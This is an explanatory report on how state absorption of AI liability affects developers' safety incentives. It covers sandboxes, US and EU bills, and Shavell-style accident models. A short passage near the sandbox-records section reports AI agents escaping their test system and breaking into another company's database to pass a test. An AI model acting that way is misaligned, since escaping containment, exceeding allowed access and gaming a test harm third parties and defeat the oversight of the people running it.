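# What happens to developer safety incentives when the state absorbs AI liability

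## What it means for the state to take over liability

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. When an AI product injures someone, that duty can fall on the developer (the firm that built the system) or the deployer (the firm or public body that put it to use). Some scholars, companies and legislators want governments to pay part of the damages or limit what courts can make a firm pay. They argue variously that small firms cannot bear the risk, that victims cannot prove their cases, or that some losses would bankrupt anyone. The standard worry about all such plans is that firms that no longer pay for harm will spend less on preventing it.

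Several of the plans concern regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a regulator lets selected firms test a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator launched the first one in 2015 for financial technology, according to Tran's *Who Foots the Bill* (2025), and governments have since adapted the design to AI. Sandbox tests can involve real people. The EU AI Act's definition, given in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), allows for testing in real-world conditions for a limited time under a regulator's supervision.

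### One injured patient

Suppose a hospital joins a sandbox to test an AI triage tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The developer trained it mostly on men's records. A woman comes in with an atypical heart attack, the tool ranks her low, the staff follow the ranking, and she waits four hours. She survives with a damaged heart and losses of €1 million. This case is invented, but *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article on cancer care, gives a similar example of possible hospital liability under Romanian law: a triage algorithm that underdiagnoses certain groups of patients.

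Under ordinary negligence law, an injured patient has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below the proper standard, and so caused her injury. She can sue the hospital, the doctor or the developer, but the developer may be the hardest to hold liable. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases, studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, and found that plaintiffs struggle when they cannot identify a specific design defect. They must show how and why the error occurred, not just that the output was wrong. In one 2023 case, heart-screening software classed a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the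 licence agreement gave physicians the final decision.

If the woman in the example cannot prove fault, she bears the million herself. Liability today therefore gives firms a weaker incentive to prevent harm than paying for all of it would, and state cover removes that incentive.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and the patient needs to prove only that the tool caused her injury. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of the subject, notes that courts mostly use negligence and keep strict liability for especially dangerous activities such as blasting. Under either rule, a firm can pay only what it has. A start-up with €300,000 in the bank cannot pay a €1 million award, which makes it what economists call judgment-proof, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.

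### Five forms of state cover

A state can intervene in AI liability in five main ways. Immunity bars victims from suing a firm for certain harms. A liability cap limits what the firm pays. An indemnity is the state's promise to pay damages that the firm owes. A no-fault fund pays victims without proof that anyone was negligent. A backstop is state money that pays only for damages above the amount covered by the firm or its insurers. The table applies each to the triage case, assuming that the developer is the party at risk and can afford the damages, and that strict liability applies wherever the victim can still sue, except in the negligence row.

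| Arrangement | Who pays the patient | What the developer pays for one more €1 million injury | Can she sue the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer if it was careless; otherwise nobody | €1 million if careless, otherwise nothing | Yes, with proof of fault |
| Strict liability | The developer | €1 million | Yes, without proof of fault |
| Immunity | Nobody, or another defendant such as the hospital | Nothing | No |
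| Cap of €200,000 per injury | The developer up to the cap; she bears the rest unless the state adds to it | €200,000 | Yes, up to the cap |
| Indemnity | The state | Nothing, unless its fee goes up | Yes |
| No-fault fund | The fund, out of taxes or a levy on firms | Nothing, unless its levy goes up | Depends on the scheme |
| Backstop above €50 million | The developer or its insurer | €1 million, or a deductible and a higher premium | Yes |

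Immunity differs from the other forms because the treasury need not spend anything. The loss stays with the victim or moves to someone else she can sue. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would grant such immunity. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, explains that developers who publish detailed documentation would escape liability for errors their systems make when licensed professionals use them, and that those professionals, including physicians, would be liable for the damage.

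Two forms that affect the victim similarly can affect the firm very differently, depending on their terms. A cap can apply to each accident or to a firm's total bill, and a firm that has already reached a total cap pays nothing for the next injury. A cap can also be combined with other rules. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends limited liability for AI catastrophes on the model of nuclear power, but would make it strict, place it on the developer alone and require insurance for it. Indemnities differ in whether the state charges for them. The mandatory government indemnity that Trout (2024) proposes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* would carry a fee based on each developer's risk, so a firm would pay less if it made its system safer, an incentive that a free indemnity lacks.

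### Who can prevent what

Developers and deployers control different precautions. The developer of the triage tool could have tested it on women's records or warned hospitals that it hadn't done so. The hospital could have checked the tool against its own patients, trained the nurses, and kept enough staff to catch a bad ranking. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, divides responsibility in much the same way, placing it mainly on the maker when a system fails despite appropriate use, and mainly on the institution when it deploys a system without local validation, training or monitoring.

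So it matters which of the two the state covers. Haykel argues that developers can often prevent harm most cheaply, because they control the design, the training data and the safety protocols. On that view, a shield for developers alone removes liability pressure from the party best able to prevent harm.

Sales contracts may restore some of the pressure on developers. A hospital that expects to pay for the tool's mistakes has a reason to demand test results or a lower price before it signs. Hospitals are currently in a good position to do this because many vendors want their business and their data. Mello told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that hospitals should use licensing contracts to make developers carry a fair share of liability. Mello and Guha suggest clauses under which developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment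 or misuse. Such a clause is a private indemnity that shifts costs between two parties who can each reduce the risk, whereas a state indemnity shifts them to the state, which takes no part in the negotiation. Bargaining looks much less promising where a few large developers sell to many small customers.

### Care, activity and moral hazard

Care is what a firm spends or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe. Suppose that retesting the triage tool on women's records would cost €60,000 and would cut the chance of one €1 million injury during the trial by ten percentage points. Under strict liability, the retest saves the developer €100,000 in expected damages, which is more than it costs. With a cap of €200,000, it saves only €20,000, so a developer that considers only damages skips it. With immunity or a free indemnity, it saves nothing. Economists call this drop in care when someone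 else bears the cost of harm moral hazard.

Insurance does not necessarily weaken a firm's incentive to take care. Shavell shows that a firm with full liability insurance still takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe that care and sets the premium accordingly. The incentive weakens when whoever pays cannot observe the firm's care, or observes it but charges the same regardless.

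The developer also chooses how widely to deploy the tool, whether in two hospitals or two hundred. This activity level affects the number of injuries even if the developer takes all reasonable care at every installation. The distinction between care and activity level goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, a developer that meets the legal standard pays nothing for the injuries that still occur, so it has no financial reason to consider them when deciding how far to expand. Under strict liability, it pays for each of them and so expands less.

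The distinction matters for sandboxes because they are often meant to increase activity. Tran, who proposes a state-backed no-fault fund for sandbox harms, describes such a fund as a form of innovation subsidy that would let small firms take part. If state cover leads to more testing and therefore more injuries in total, its supporters may reasonably call that acceptable, but they could hardly say the same if each test became more dangerous. Accident counts from before and after a change in the law are not enough to show whether a rise came from more tests or more dangerous ones.

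### Deterrence and compensation

Damages deter the firm by charging it and compensate the victim by paying her. One payment usually does both, but the amount the firm pays can differ from the amount the victim receives. Under a free indemnity, the victim is paid in full and the developer pays nothing, while a fine charges the developer without compensating the victim. Shavell describes combining damages with a fine when money cannot repair an injury. The victim might receive only her financial losses, and the firm would also pay a fine so that its total payment reflects all the harm.

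Tran relies on this separation to answer the worry about moral hazard, arguing that deterrence can in principle survive without the firm paying full compensation, so a lighter burden need not make firms more negligent. The argument is valid, but something else has to charge the firm instead, and Tran deliberately leaves the detailed design of the scheme to later work. A fund could both compensate victims and deter firms if it collected risk-based levies or reclaimed its money from careless firms, whereas one financed by general taxation would only compensate victims.

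### Waived rules and waived damages

Much of the confusion about sandboxes comes from the word "exemption", which can mean two kinds of relief. Regulatory relief means that the authorities waive a rule or the fine for breaking it. Liability relief means that the firm does not have to pay the people it injures. The EU grants only regulatory relief. The current text of Article 57 of the AI Act, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, spares participants administrative fines under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for damage to third parties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite. It would protect developers from lawsuits over harm that users do with their models, but leave in place their duties under consumer protection,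 civil rights and other statutes.

In practice, relief from regulation can also reduce liability. A negligence claim often rests on the breach of a rule. If the regulator has suspended that rule for the length of the trial, the patient loses her best evidence of fault, even though she still has the right to sue. Tran makes this point about sandboxes in general, and it suggests that a waiver can cut a firm's expected damages even if it doesn't mention liability. Strict liability is less affected because the patient does not have to prove a breach.

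### Incentives other than damages

Even a firm with complete immunity has reasons to avoid hurting people, most obviously its reputation. In 2021 Amazon's Alexa suggested to a child that she touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug, and Amazon quickly changed the software after the press reported it. In 2025 a support chatbot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, invented a company policy, and customers cancelled in large numbers until the chief executive apologised. Haykel recounts both cases, and neither company needed a court judgment to act. But customers saw these failures at once and could trace them to a named product. The woman in the emergency department may never learn that software ranked her. People harmed by AI often cannot prove, or even recognise, that a system was involved. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency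 NTIA, treats this difficulty as a barrier to legal claims, but it is equally a barrier to bad publicity.

Regulators can also put pressure on developers by refusing or withdrawing a licence. In the EU, Article 57 lets them suspend a sandbox test, or end a firm's participation, if the firm cannot reduce a serious risk. For a start-up with one product, these measures may well be a bigger threat than a lawsuit. Fines work too, but EU sandboxes waive them for firms acting in good faith. If a state added a free indemnity to such a sandbox, it would remove damages where it had already removed most fines. Criminal law can deter people whom financial penalties do not, and Shavell notes that someone with few assets to lose may still take care for fear of prison.

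A firm's own losses also give it a reason to be careful, but AI developers don't face the risk of physical injury that people in many ordinary accidents do. Drivers have a strong reason to be careful regardless of the courts, because a crash may injure them too. For this reason, Shavell suspects that lawsuits add relatively little to road safety. If a triage tool fails, its developer may lose a customer, some data and a few months of work, but the patient suffers the injury. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), an article on insurance for frontier AI, says that moral hazard is typically greater with harm to third parties for this reason. The strength of the remaining incentives is an empirical question, and it probably varies a good deal between industries.

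So far, there is very little evidence from AI itself on how state liability affects safety. State indemnity for AI sandboxes is a proposal, and most existing sandboxes leave firms liable to third parties. Tran acknowledges that the case for a fund is mainly conceptual and that data on AI sandboxes are scarce because the programmes are so new. The evidence must therefore come largely from other fields, such as vaccines, medicine and nuclear power, where lawmakers long ago shielded firms or professionals from some of the cost of harm and researchers could study the effect on safety.

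## What AI sandboxes and liability bills give firms today

Tran compared five sandboxes for AI and other new technologies, in the EU, Britain, Utah, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, and found none that commits the government to paying for harm. Firms stay liable in some form in four of the five. Brazil's 2023 plan called for a way to compensate consumers but left unclear whether firms, the state or both would fund it. American bills would go further, some by shielding developers from lawsuits and others by making them easier to sue.

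### Who pays when a sandbox test hurts someone

Article 57 of the EU AI Act keeps sandbox participants liable to third parties but waives fines under the Act. The waiver extends to another law, such as data protection law, if the authority that enforces it actively supervises the test and gives guidance on that law.

The Act doesn't create a right to damages, so an injured person has to rely on existing liability law. For the woman in the triage case, that mostly means a negligence claim under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier, but later withdrew it. The directive would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault had caused the AI's output. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for legislation after incidents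 with AI agents, including calls to settle who is responsible for harm during testing, before a product is on sale.

Strict liability may not cover people harmed in sandbox trials. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, but only for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Sandboxes are for systems that haven't yet reached that stage. A patient hurt in a trial may therefore find it harder to claim under the directive than one hurt later by the finished product, though courts have yet to decide this.

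Britain's financial regulator takes a similar approach to the EU. According to Tran, its sandbox relief does not limit what firms owe consumers, and the regulator expects firms to provide redress where necessary. The law behind Utah's AI learning laboratory, the state's version of a sandbox, explicitly exempts the state from liability for any claims, losses or expenses that arise from a firm's participation. A business also cannot escape Utah's consumer protection law by arguing that the AI, rather than the business, made the offending statement.

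Utah instead offers firms a contract called regulatory mitigation. The contract can lower civil fines, give the firm time to correct a breach before any penalty, and set out when the firm must pay restitution to users. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, created a sandbox that allows tests of up to 36 months. During a test, the attorney general cannot pursue a participant for breaking a rule the programme has waived, and state agencies cannot fine the firm or revoke its licence for it. These provisions limit public enforcement but don't commit Texas to paying anyone's damages.

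None of the three statutes, in the EU, Utah or Texas, makes liability insurance a general condition of entry. Utah comes closest, since applicants must show that they have enough money to meet their obligations during the test. This weakens the claim that sandbox firms remain fully liable. The start-up with €300,000 in the bank can enter a European sandbox with nothing to cover the rest of a €1 million award. EU law does require member states to have compensation arrangements, such as insurance or a guarantee, for people injured in drug trials. If a hospital tested a new heart drug and a new triage algorithm, only the patients in the drug trial would be assured of compensation.

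### How a waived rule weakens a negligence claim

Suspending a safety rule can deprive an injured patient of her best evidence of fault. For example, a rule might require developers of triage tools to check accuracy separately for men and women, and a sandbox might suspend it while a tool is being tested. Outside the sandbox, the patient's lawyer would begin by showing that the developer had broken the rule. In many American states, breaking a safety statute can establish negligence by itself, and elsewhere it is at least strong evidence.

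Inside the sandbox, the plaintiff's lawyer has no regulatory breach to point to, and must use expert witnesses to convince the court of what a reasonable developer would have done, in a field with few settled practices. The developer can produce a test plan that the regulator approved. Tran argues that a court may read this kind of regulatory leniency as official acceptance of the practice.

The waiver can affect care much as a cap does. In the earlier example, retesting the tool on women's records costs €60,000 and prevents €100,000 in expected harm. If a patient hurt by the unretested tool would win her case 70% of the time, skipping the retest costs the developer €70,000 in expected damages. A developer that considers only damages will therefore pay for the retest. If the waiver lowers her chance of winning to 40%, expected damages fall to €40,000 and the developer skips it. Both percentages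 are invented for the example.

Opaque systems make this worse. Tran notes that a victim who cannot point to a broken rule has to rely more on tracing the harm, and even the engineers who built a large neural network may struggle to explain a given output. The waiver therefore removes the easier kind of proof and leaves the kind that plaintiffs in software cases already find hardest.

A waiver's effect on a negligence claim depends on which rule it suspends. Suspending a registration fee or a filing deadline leaves the claim unchanged, while suspending a testing standard could severely weaken it. A sandbox might also help a victim. The agreed plan can replace the old standard with a new one, and the victim can then use a developer's departure from the plan as evidence of fault. A supervised trial probably also leaves better records than an ordinary product launch. A legislature that wanted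 to protect claims could provide that a waiver does not affect the standard of care in a civil suit.

Defenders of sandboxes reply that regulators usually require firms to have risk controls before admitting them, which should keep the danger to outsiders small. Tran answers that firms can choose the sandbox with the loosest requirements, and that governments eager for investment may compete to offer it. Support for this comes from financial technology, where organised pressure for consumer protection is weak except just after a crisis. This makes a race to the bottom plausible, but it does not show that firms took less care inside a sandbox than they would have outside.

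A firm owes damages only if someone is injured, but a regulator can fine it for running an unacceptable risk even if nobody is hurt. When a sandbox suspends those fines, a developer that takes a dangerous shortcut may pay nothing as long as nobody is injured.

### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal version in September 2025. *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes SANDBOX Act to Waive Federal Regulations* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025) describes a bill that would let AI developers ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations. A waiver would last two years, with up to four renewals, for a maximum of ten years. Applicants would have to describe foreseeable risks to health, safety and consumers' finances and show that the benefits outweigh them.

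Under the bill, a firm with a waiver would keep its civil and criminal liability for harm from its product, as Hendrix and Lennett report, so an injured person could still sue. The firm would also have to report incidents under a public disclosure scheme. Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, accused the bill of favouring "corporate immunity". Cruz told a hearing that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that people who build or use AI would have to follow the same laws as everyone else. He is right on the narrow legal question of whether firms would remain liable.

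Public Citizen's complaint fits better with a waiver's effect on the suit, and the procedure gives more reason for that worry than there is in Europe. The agency responsible for a rule would have 90 days to review an application. If it neither decided nor asked for more time, the White House office could presume that it had no objection. A developer might then defend itself in court with a waiver that no specialist regulator had examined. The developer would surely offer the waiver as evidence of reasonable care, though a sensible court would give it little weight. Over a ten-year test, the suspended standard could also disappear from ordinary practice, leaving courts without the benchmark they would have used to judge the firm.

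### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced on 12 June 2025, would give developers immunity for errors their products make when a "learned professional" uses them to serve a client. The bill's findings name healthcare, law and finance as examples (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025). The bill does not tie this immunity to a trial period or a supervising regulator, so it would last as long as the developer met the conditions.

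Those conditions require the developer to publish a model card before release, a technical document covering training data sources, evaluation methods and results, intended uses, limitations and measures against errors. The developer must also publish the model specification. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the model's known limitations and failure modes, and its appropriate uses.

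The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or any use outside professional work. To keep it, the developer must also update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way in which the product fails. A developer that misses this deadline loses protection only for later harm caused by the missing update.

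Under the bill, a developer that trained the triage tool mostly on men's records could disclose this in the model card, warn hospitals that its accuracy for women is uncertain, and sell it without paying for the €60,000 retest. If a physician relied on the tool and the woman suffered her heart damage, she would have no negligence claim against the developer. The warning has some value because the hospital can act on it. But the bill would give developers immunity in return for describing a weakness, and they could recover the cost of fixing it only from customers, if at all.

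The bill could also give developers a reason to test less. Its duties to warn and to update cover limitations the developer knows of and failures it discovers, and a developer that runs few tests discovers few failures. The bill contains two checks on this. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, and a developer that deliberately avoided looking for problems might count as reckless. But if the whole industry tests lightly, a light model card satisfies the first check.

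A further problem is that the bill's override of state law would cover "any claim arising under State law" against an immune developer for an error in professional use. Hospitals might hope to shift the cost back to developers with an indemnity clause in the software licence, but a suit to enforce a contract is itself a claim under state law, so the override, read literally, could block it. A judge might well allow the suit, because courts often distinguish duties that the state imposes from promises that a company makes voluntarily. If not, the bill would remove private bargaining that could otherwise keep some pressure on developers.

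The bill went to the Commerce Committee. Congress had not enacted it by 1 December 2025, the start date set in its text.

OpenAI has also sought liability protection, though not always from damages for injury. In March 2025, in its submission to the White House consultation on an AI action plan, it proposed liability protections for companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership, including sandboxes. These protections would include relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. Such relief limits which governments can regulate a firm, but does not by itself determine whether an injured person can sue.

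The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in April 2026 would shield developers of the most expensive models from liability for catastrophic harms if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Like the RISE Act, it offers immunity in return for publication, but it covers mass casualties and enormous property losses, while the RISE Act covers harm to a professional's individual clients. A developer probably couldn't pay for all of a loss that large even without the shield, so the bill would remove less deterrence than the size of the harm suggests. It would still remove some, because without the bill the firm could lose everything it owns.

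### What the Treasury refused

On 15 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that AI labs were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress should not grant one. He said "the best way to guarantee safety" was for creators to be liable for what they build. *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026) compares the remark with an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a few days earlier. Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down and had asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the companies worked out voluntary standards.

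That request concerned antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to hold back production. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers have since sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over the alleged agreement. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, found that the idea had also reached Congress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability, so people disagree about how narrow the request was, though not about whether it concerned antitrust law.

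*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in a television interview on 21 September, Bessent portrayed the labs as warning of a 10% chance of extinction and then asking the government to take on their liability. An antitrust waiver would not shift that liability, and the triage patient could sue on the same terms with or without it. A waiver might even lead to more care, since a company may accept a costly precaution more readily if its rivals agree to accept it too. The Illinois bill fits Bessent's description far better, but that was a state bill that one lab had supported months before.

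His statement is therefore weak evidence of how Washington would receive a well-designed indemnity or backstop, which nobody in this exchange had requested. It does show how poor the political climate for one had become by the autumn of 2026.

Refusing an exemption also leaves developers with only the liability they already had, which may be modest. Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for harm by AI agents. There are few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who instructed the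 agent. If the experts are right, companies may reasonably discount the threat of liability that the administration is relying on for safety.

### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

Several members of Congress responded to the same uncertainty by trying to write the missing rules. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents.

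Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts followed on 7 October with the CLAIM Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as draft legislation to clarify when developers are liable for harm by their agents and to make it easier for third parties to sue them. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the draft as a way to help people harmed by AI recover damages. The CLAIM Act addresses the difficulty victims have in winning lawsuits, whereas most of the sandbox rules preserve their right to sue but do nothing about that difficulty.

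The SAFE AI Act combines liability with direct regulation. Its three House sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and promised that states could adopt stronger protections. The draft text was released on 2 December, according to the Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

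A rule that bases liability on a model's unintended action could spare victims much of the argument about what a reasonable developer would have done, so it might survive a regulatory waiver better than a negligence claim does. The rule is easier to apply when the action is plainly unintended, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. It is harder to apply to a triage tool that ranks a patient too low, because the tool is doing its intended job badly, and lawyers could argue for years over whether a wrong ranking counts as an unintended action.

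The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. A developer later sued over a model that had passed could make the same argument as a firm with an approved sandbox plan, that the government had reviewed the product and let it go ahead. This argument would be largely irrelevant if liability did not depend on fault.

As of 4 December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Even if Congress passed it at once, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill that would give developers a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that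 the negotiators had published no text and that the draft would override state AI laws. Developers' incentives would depend heavily on whether an injured person could sue for breach of this duty or only the government could enforce it.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that it has not passed by then, whether to shield developers from liability or expose them to it, lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress.

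### Records of harm and safety in sandboxes

None of these legal texts shows how firms behave once a sandbox admits them. The best-known statistical work on the subject, by the economist Giulia Cornelli and colleagues, found that firms in Britain's financial sandbox raised about 15% more capital after entry. This finding reflects investors' decisions and doesn't show whether the firms tested their products more carefully or hurt more customers.

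Europe should eventually produce better information. The AI Act requires national authorities to report on their sandboxes every year, starting a year after each one opens, and to publish the reports or summaries of them. The reports must cover incidents. But the Act as adopted in 2024 gave member states until August 2026 to have a sandbox running, so a country that opened one at the deadline would not owe its first report until the summer of 2027. Texas requires participants to report quarterly on how their systems perform and how they are addressing risks. Those reports could in time show changes in conduct as well as injuries.

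Incident counts alone would not show how much care firms take. A regulator that admits only well-run firms will see few accidents, however weak the incentives inside the sandbox are. A regulator that monitors closely will also record more incidents than one that doesn't, even if its firms are safer. To separate the effect of liability relief from the effect of selection, researchers would need to compare admitted firms with similar firms that narrowly missed admission, or study a sandbox that changed its terms partway through. They would also need to know how many tests were run and how many people were exposed, and to measure precaution directly, such as by the money a firm spent on testing before release or the time it took to fix a known fault.

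Testing can harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test system and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to pass the test. Pringle reports that Bessent called the incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management. The test was not run under a sandbox's relaxed rules, and no government had offered to pay for the damage, so any carelessness behind the incident arose under ordinary liability.

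## What economic theory and laboratory experiments predict about care

Sandbox records cannot yet show whether state cover makes AI firms less careful, so predictions have to start from theory. Economists have studied the general question since the 1970s, mostly with one simple model of accidents. The model predicts that free cover reduces care, except under some conditions where it would not and a few where it would make firms more careful.

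### The accident model

A firm spends x on care. The more it spends, the lower the yearly chance of an accident, p(x), although each extra dollar reduces that chance by less than the one before. If an accident happens, the firm pays L. The firm chooses x to minimize its total expected cost, x + p(x)L, so it keeps spending until the last dollar of care cuts its expected payments by one dollar, which is where −p′(x)L = 1.

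The best level of care for society comes from the same calculation with the whole harm, h, in place of L. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes therefore takes this level of care, a result Shavell credits to a 1973 paper by Brown. If the firm pays for only part of the harm, it spends too little on care.

Suppose an AI system could cause an accident that does $100 million of harm, and that a round of safety tests before each release would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1%. The tests would then reduce expected harm from $2 million to $1 million a year. A developer that is strictly liable and can afford the damages would save that $1 million, so it would spend up to that amount each year on the tests and would run them if they cost $600,000.

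An accident would bankrupt a smaller developer with assets of $20 million, and others would bear the remaining $80 million of the loss. The tests save this developer only 1% of $20 million, or $200,000 a year, so it skips them. The table gives the yearly saving for each developer under strict liability and four kinds of state intervention. A developer that considers only its expected payments runs the tests if its saving is above $600,000.

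| Arrangement | Saving for a developer that can pay $100 million | Saving for a developer with $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no cover | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Liability capped at $80 million | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Liability capped at $50 million | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| Free indemnity for all damages | Nothing | Nothing |
| Compulsory full indemnity, with a fee that matches the risk | $1 million | $1 million |

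The large developer still runs the tests under the $80 million cap but not under the $50 million cap, because testing is worthwhile for it only if its liability exceeds $60 million. Neither cap affects the small developer, because bankruptcy already limits its losses to $20 million. A free indemnity removes a $1 million incentive to test from the large developer, but only $200,000 from the small one, which was already too little to make it run the tests.

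In the last row, the fee is $2 million a year without the tests and $1 million with them, so the small developer gains $1 million by testing, five times as much as it would with no cover. The effect of cover on care therefore depends on what the firm would have paid without it and on how the state prices it. A free indemnity reduces care most among firms that could have paid for their accidents, while well-priced cover increases care most among firms that could not.

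"Assets" here means everything the owners would lose in a bankruptcy, including the value that investors put on the company's future. A start-up with little cash and a high valuation therefore has more at stake than its cash. A rich company may be able to limit what it has at stake by putting a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets of its own.

### Negligence and the chance of being sued

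Most claims against AI developers would be for negligence. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that care depends less on a firm's wealth under negligence than under strict liability. If courts treat the tests as the legal standard, a developer expects to pay 2% of L each year if it skips them and nothing if it runs them. The tests therefore save it 2% of L, compared with 1% under strict liability. A developer will run them if it has at least $30 million at stake, half the amount needed under strict liability. The $50 million cap therefore does not change the large developer's decision. The small developer still skips the tests, because they save it only $400,000.

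This calculation optimistically assumes that careless developers always have to pay. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) adds a term q for the probability that a victim sues. A firm with assets y then minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. The term q can also stand for the chance that the victim wins.

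If q is one half, the tests save a solvent developer $1 million a year under negligence, which is still enough to justify running them. With the $50 million cap as well, they save only $500,000, which isn't enough. Neither the cap nor the difficulty of proof alone would have stopped the developer from testing. This is a reason to worry about caps in AI in particular, where claims are already hard to prove.

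### Whether the state can observe care

A risk-based fee encourages testing only if the state can tell whether the developer ran the tests. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) analyses insurance separately for insurers that can observe care and insurers that cannot, and *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell, 1982) extends the analysis to liability. If the state cannot tell, a fully covered developer pays the $2 million fee whether or not it tests, so it spends nothing on tests.

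The usual remedy when insurers cannot observe care is partial cover. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, gives the example of a $1,000 precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. Someone with $60,000 of cover bears the other $40,000. The precaution reduces his expected losses by $1,200, so he takes it, and the insurer, anticipating this, bases the premium on the 7% risk. He may well prefer this $4,200 policy to full cover, which would cost him $10,000.

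In the AI example, a developer will pay $600,000 for tests that nobody can check only if it bears at least $60 million of the loss. The state could therefore cover at most the remaining $40 million. A developer with $20 million cannot bear a $60 million share, so no deductible would make it run the tests.

A state that wants developers to keep a share of the risk would also have to write that share into the scheme, because it can't assume that partial cover will emerge by itself. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observed that American physicians carried virtually complete insurance, although theory predicted that they would share the losses. Her explanation is that courts make mistakes about negligence, so even careful doctors want cover, and that an insurer bearing only part of a loss has less reason to fight the claim.

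Checking care after an accident may be enough. Shavell points out that an insurer can also create the right incentive by refusing to pay if the policyholder skipped a step the policy required. A government could compensate the victim first and then reclaim the money from the careless developer. Investigating one accident is surely easier than monitoring every developer every year. But a developer can lose no more than its assets. Skipping the tests would cost the large developer an expected $2 million a year and the small one $400,000, so the small developer needs someone to check its work beforehand.

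Some kinds of care are much easier to check than others. Shavell notes that an insurer can cheaply verify a safety device, but not the quality of a nuclear operator's staff training. Similarly, an auditor of an AI firm could probably confirm that staff had run a test, but would find it harder to tell whether anyone took the results seriously. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, says insurers gather information about care through long application forms and site surveys, backed by stiff penalties for misrepresentation.

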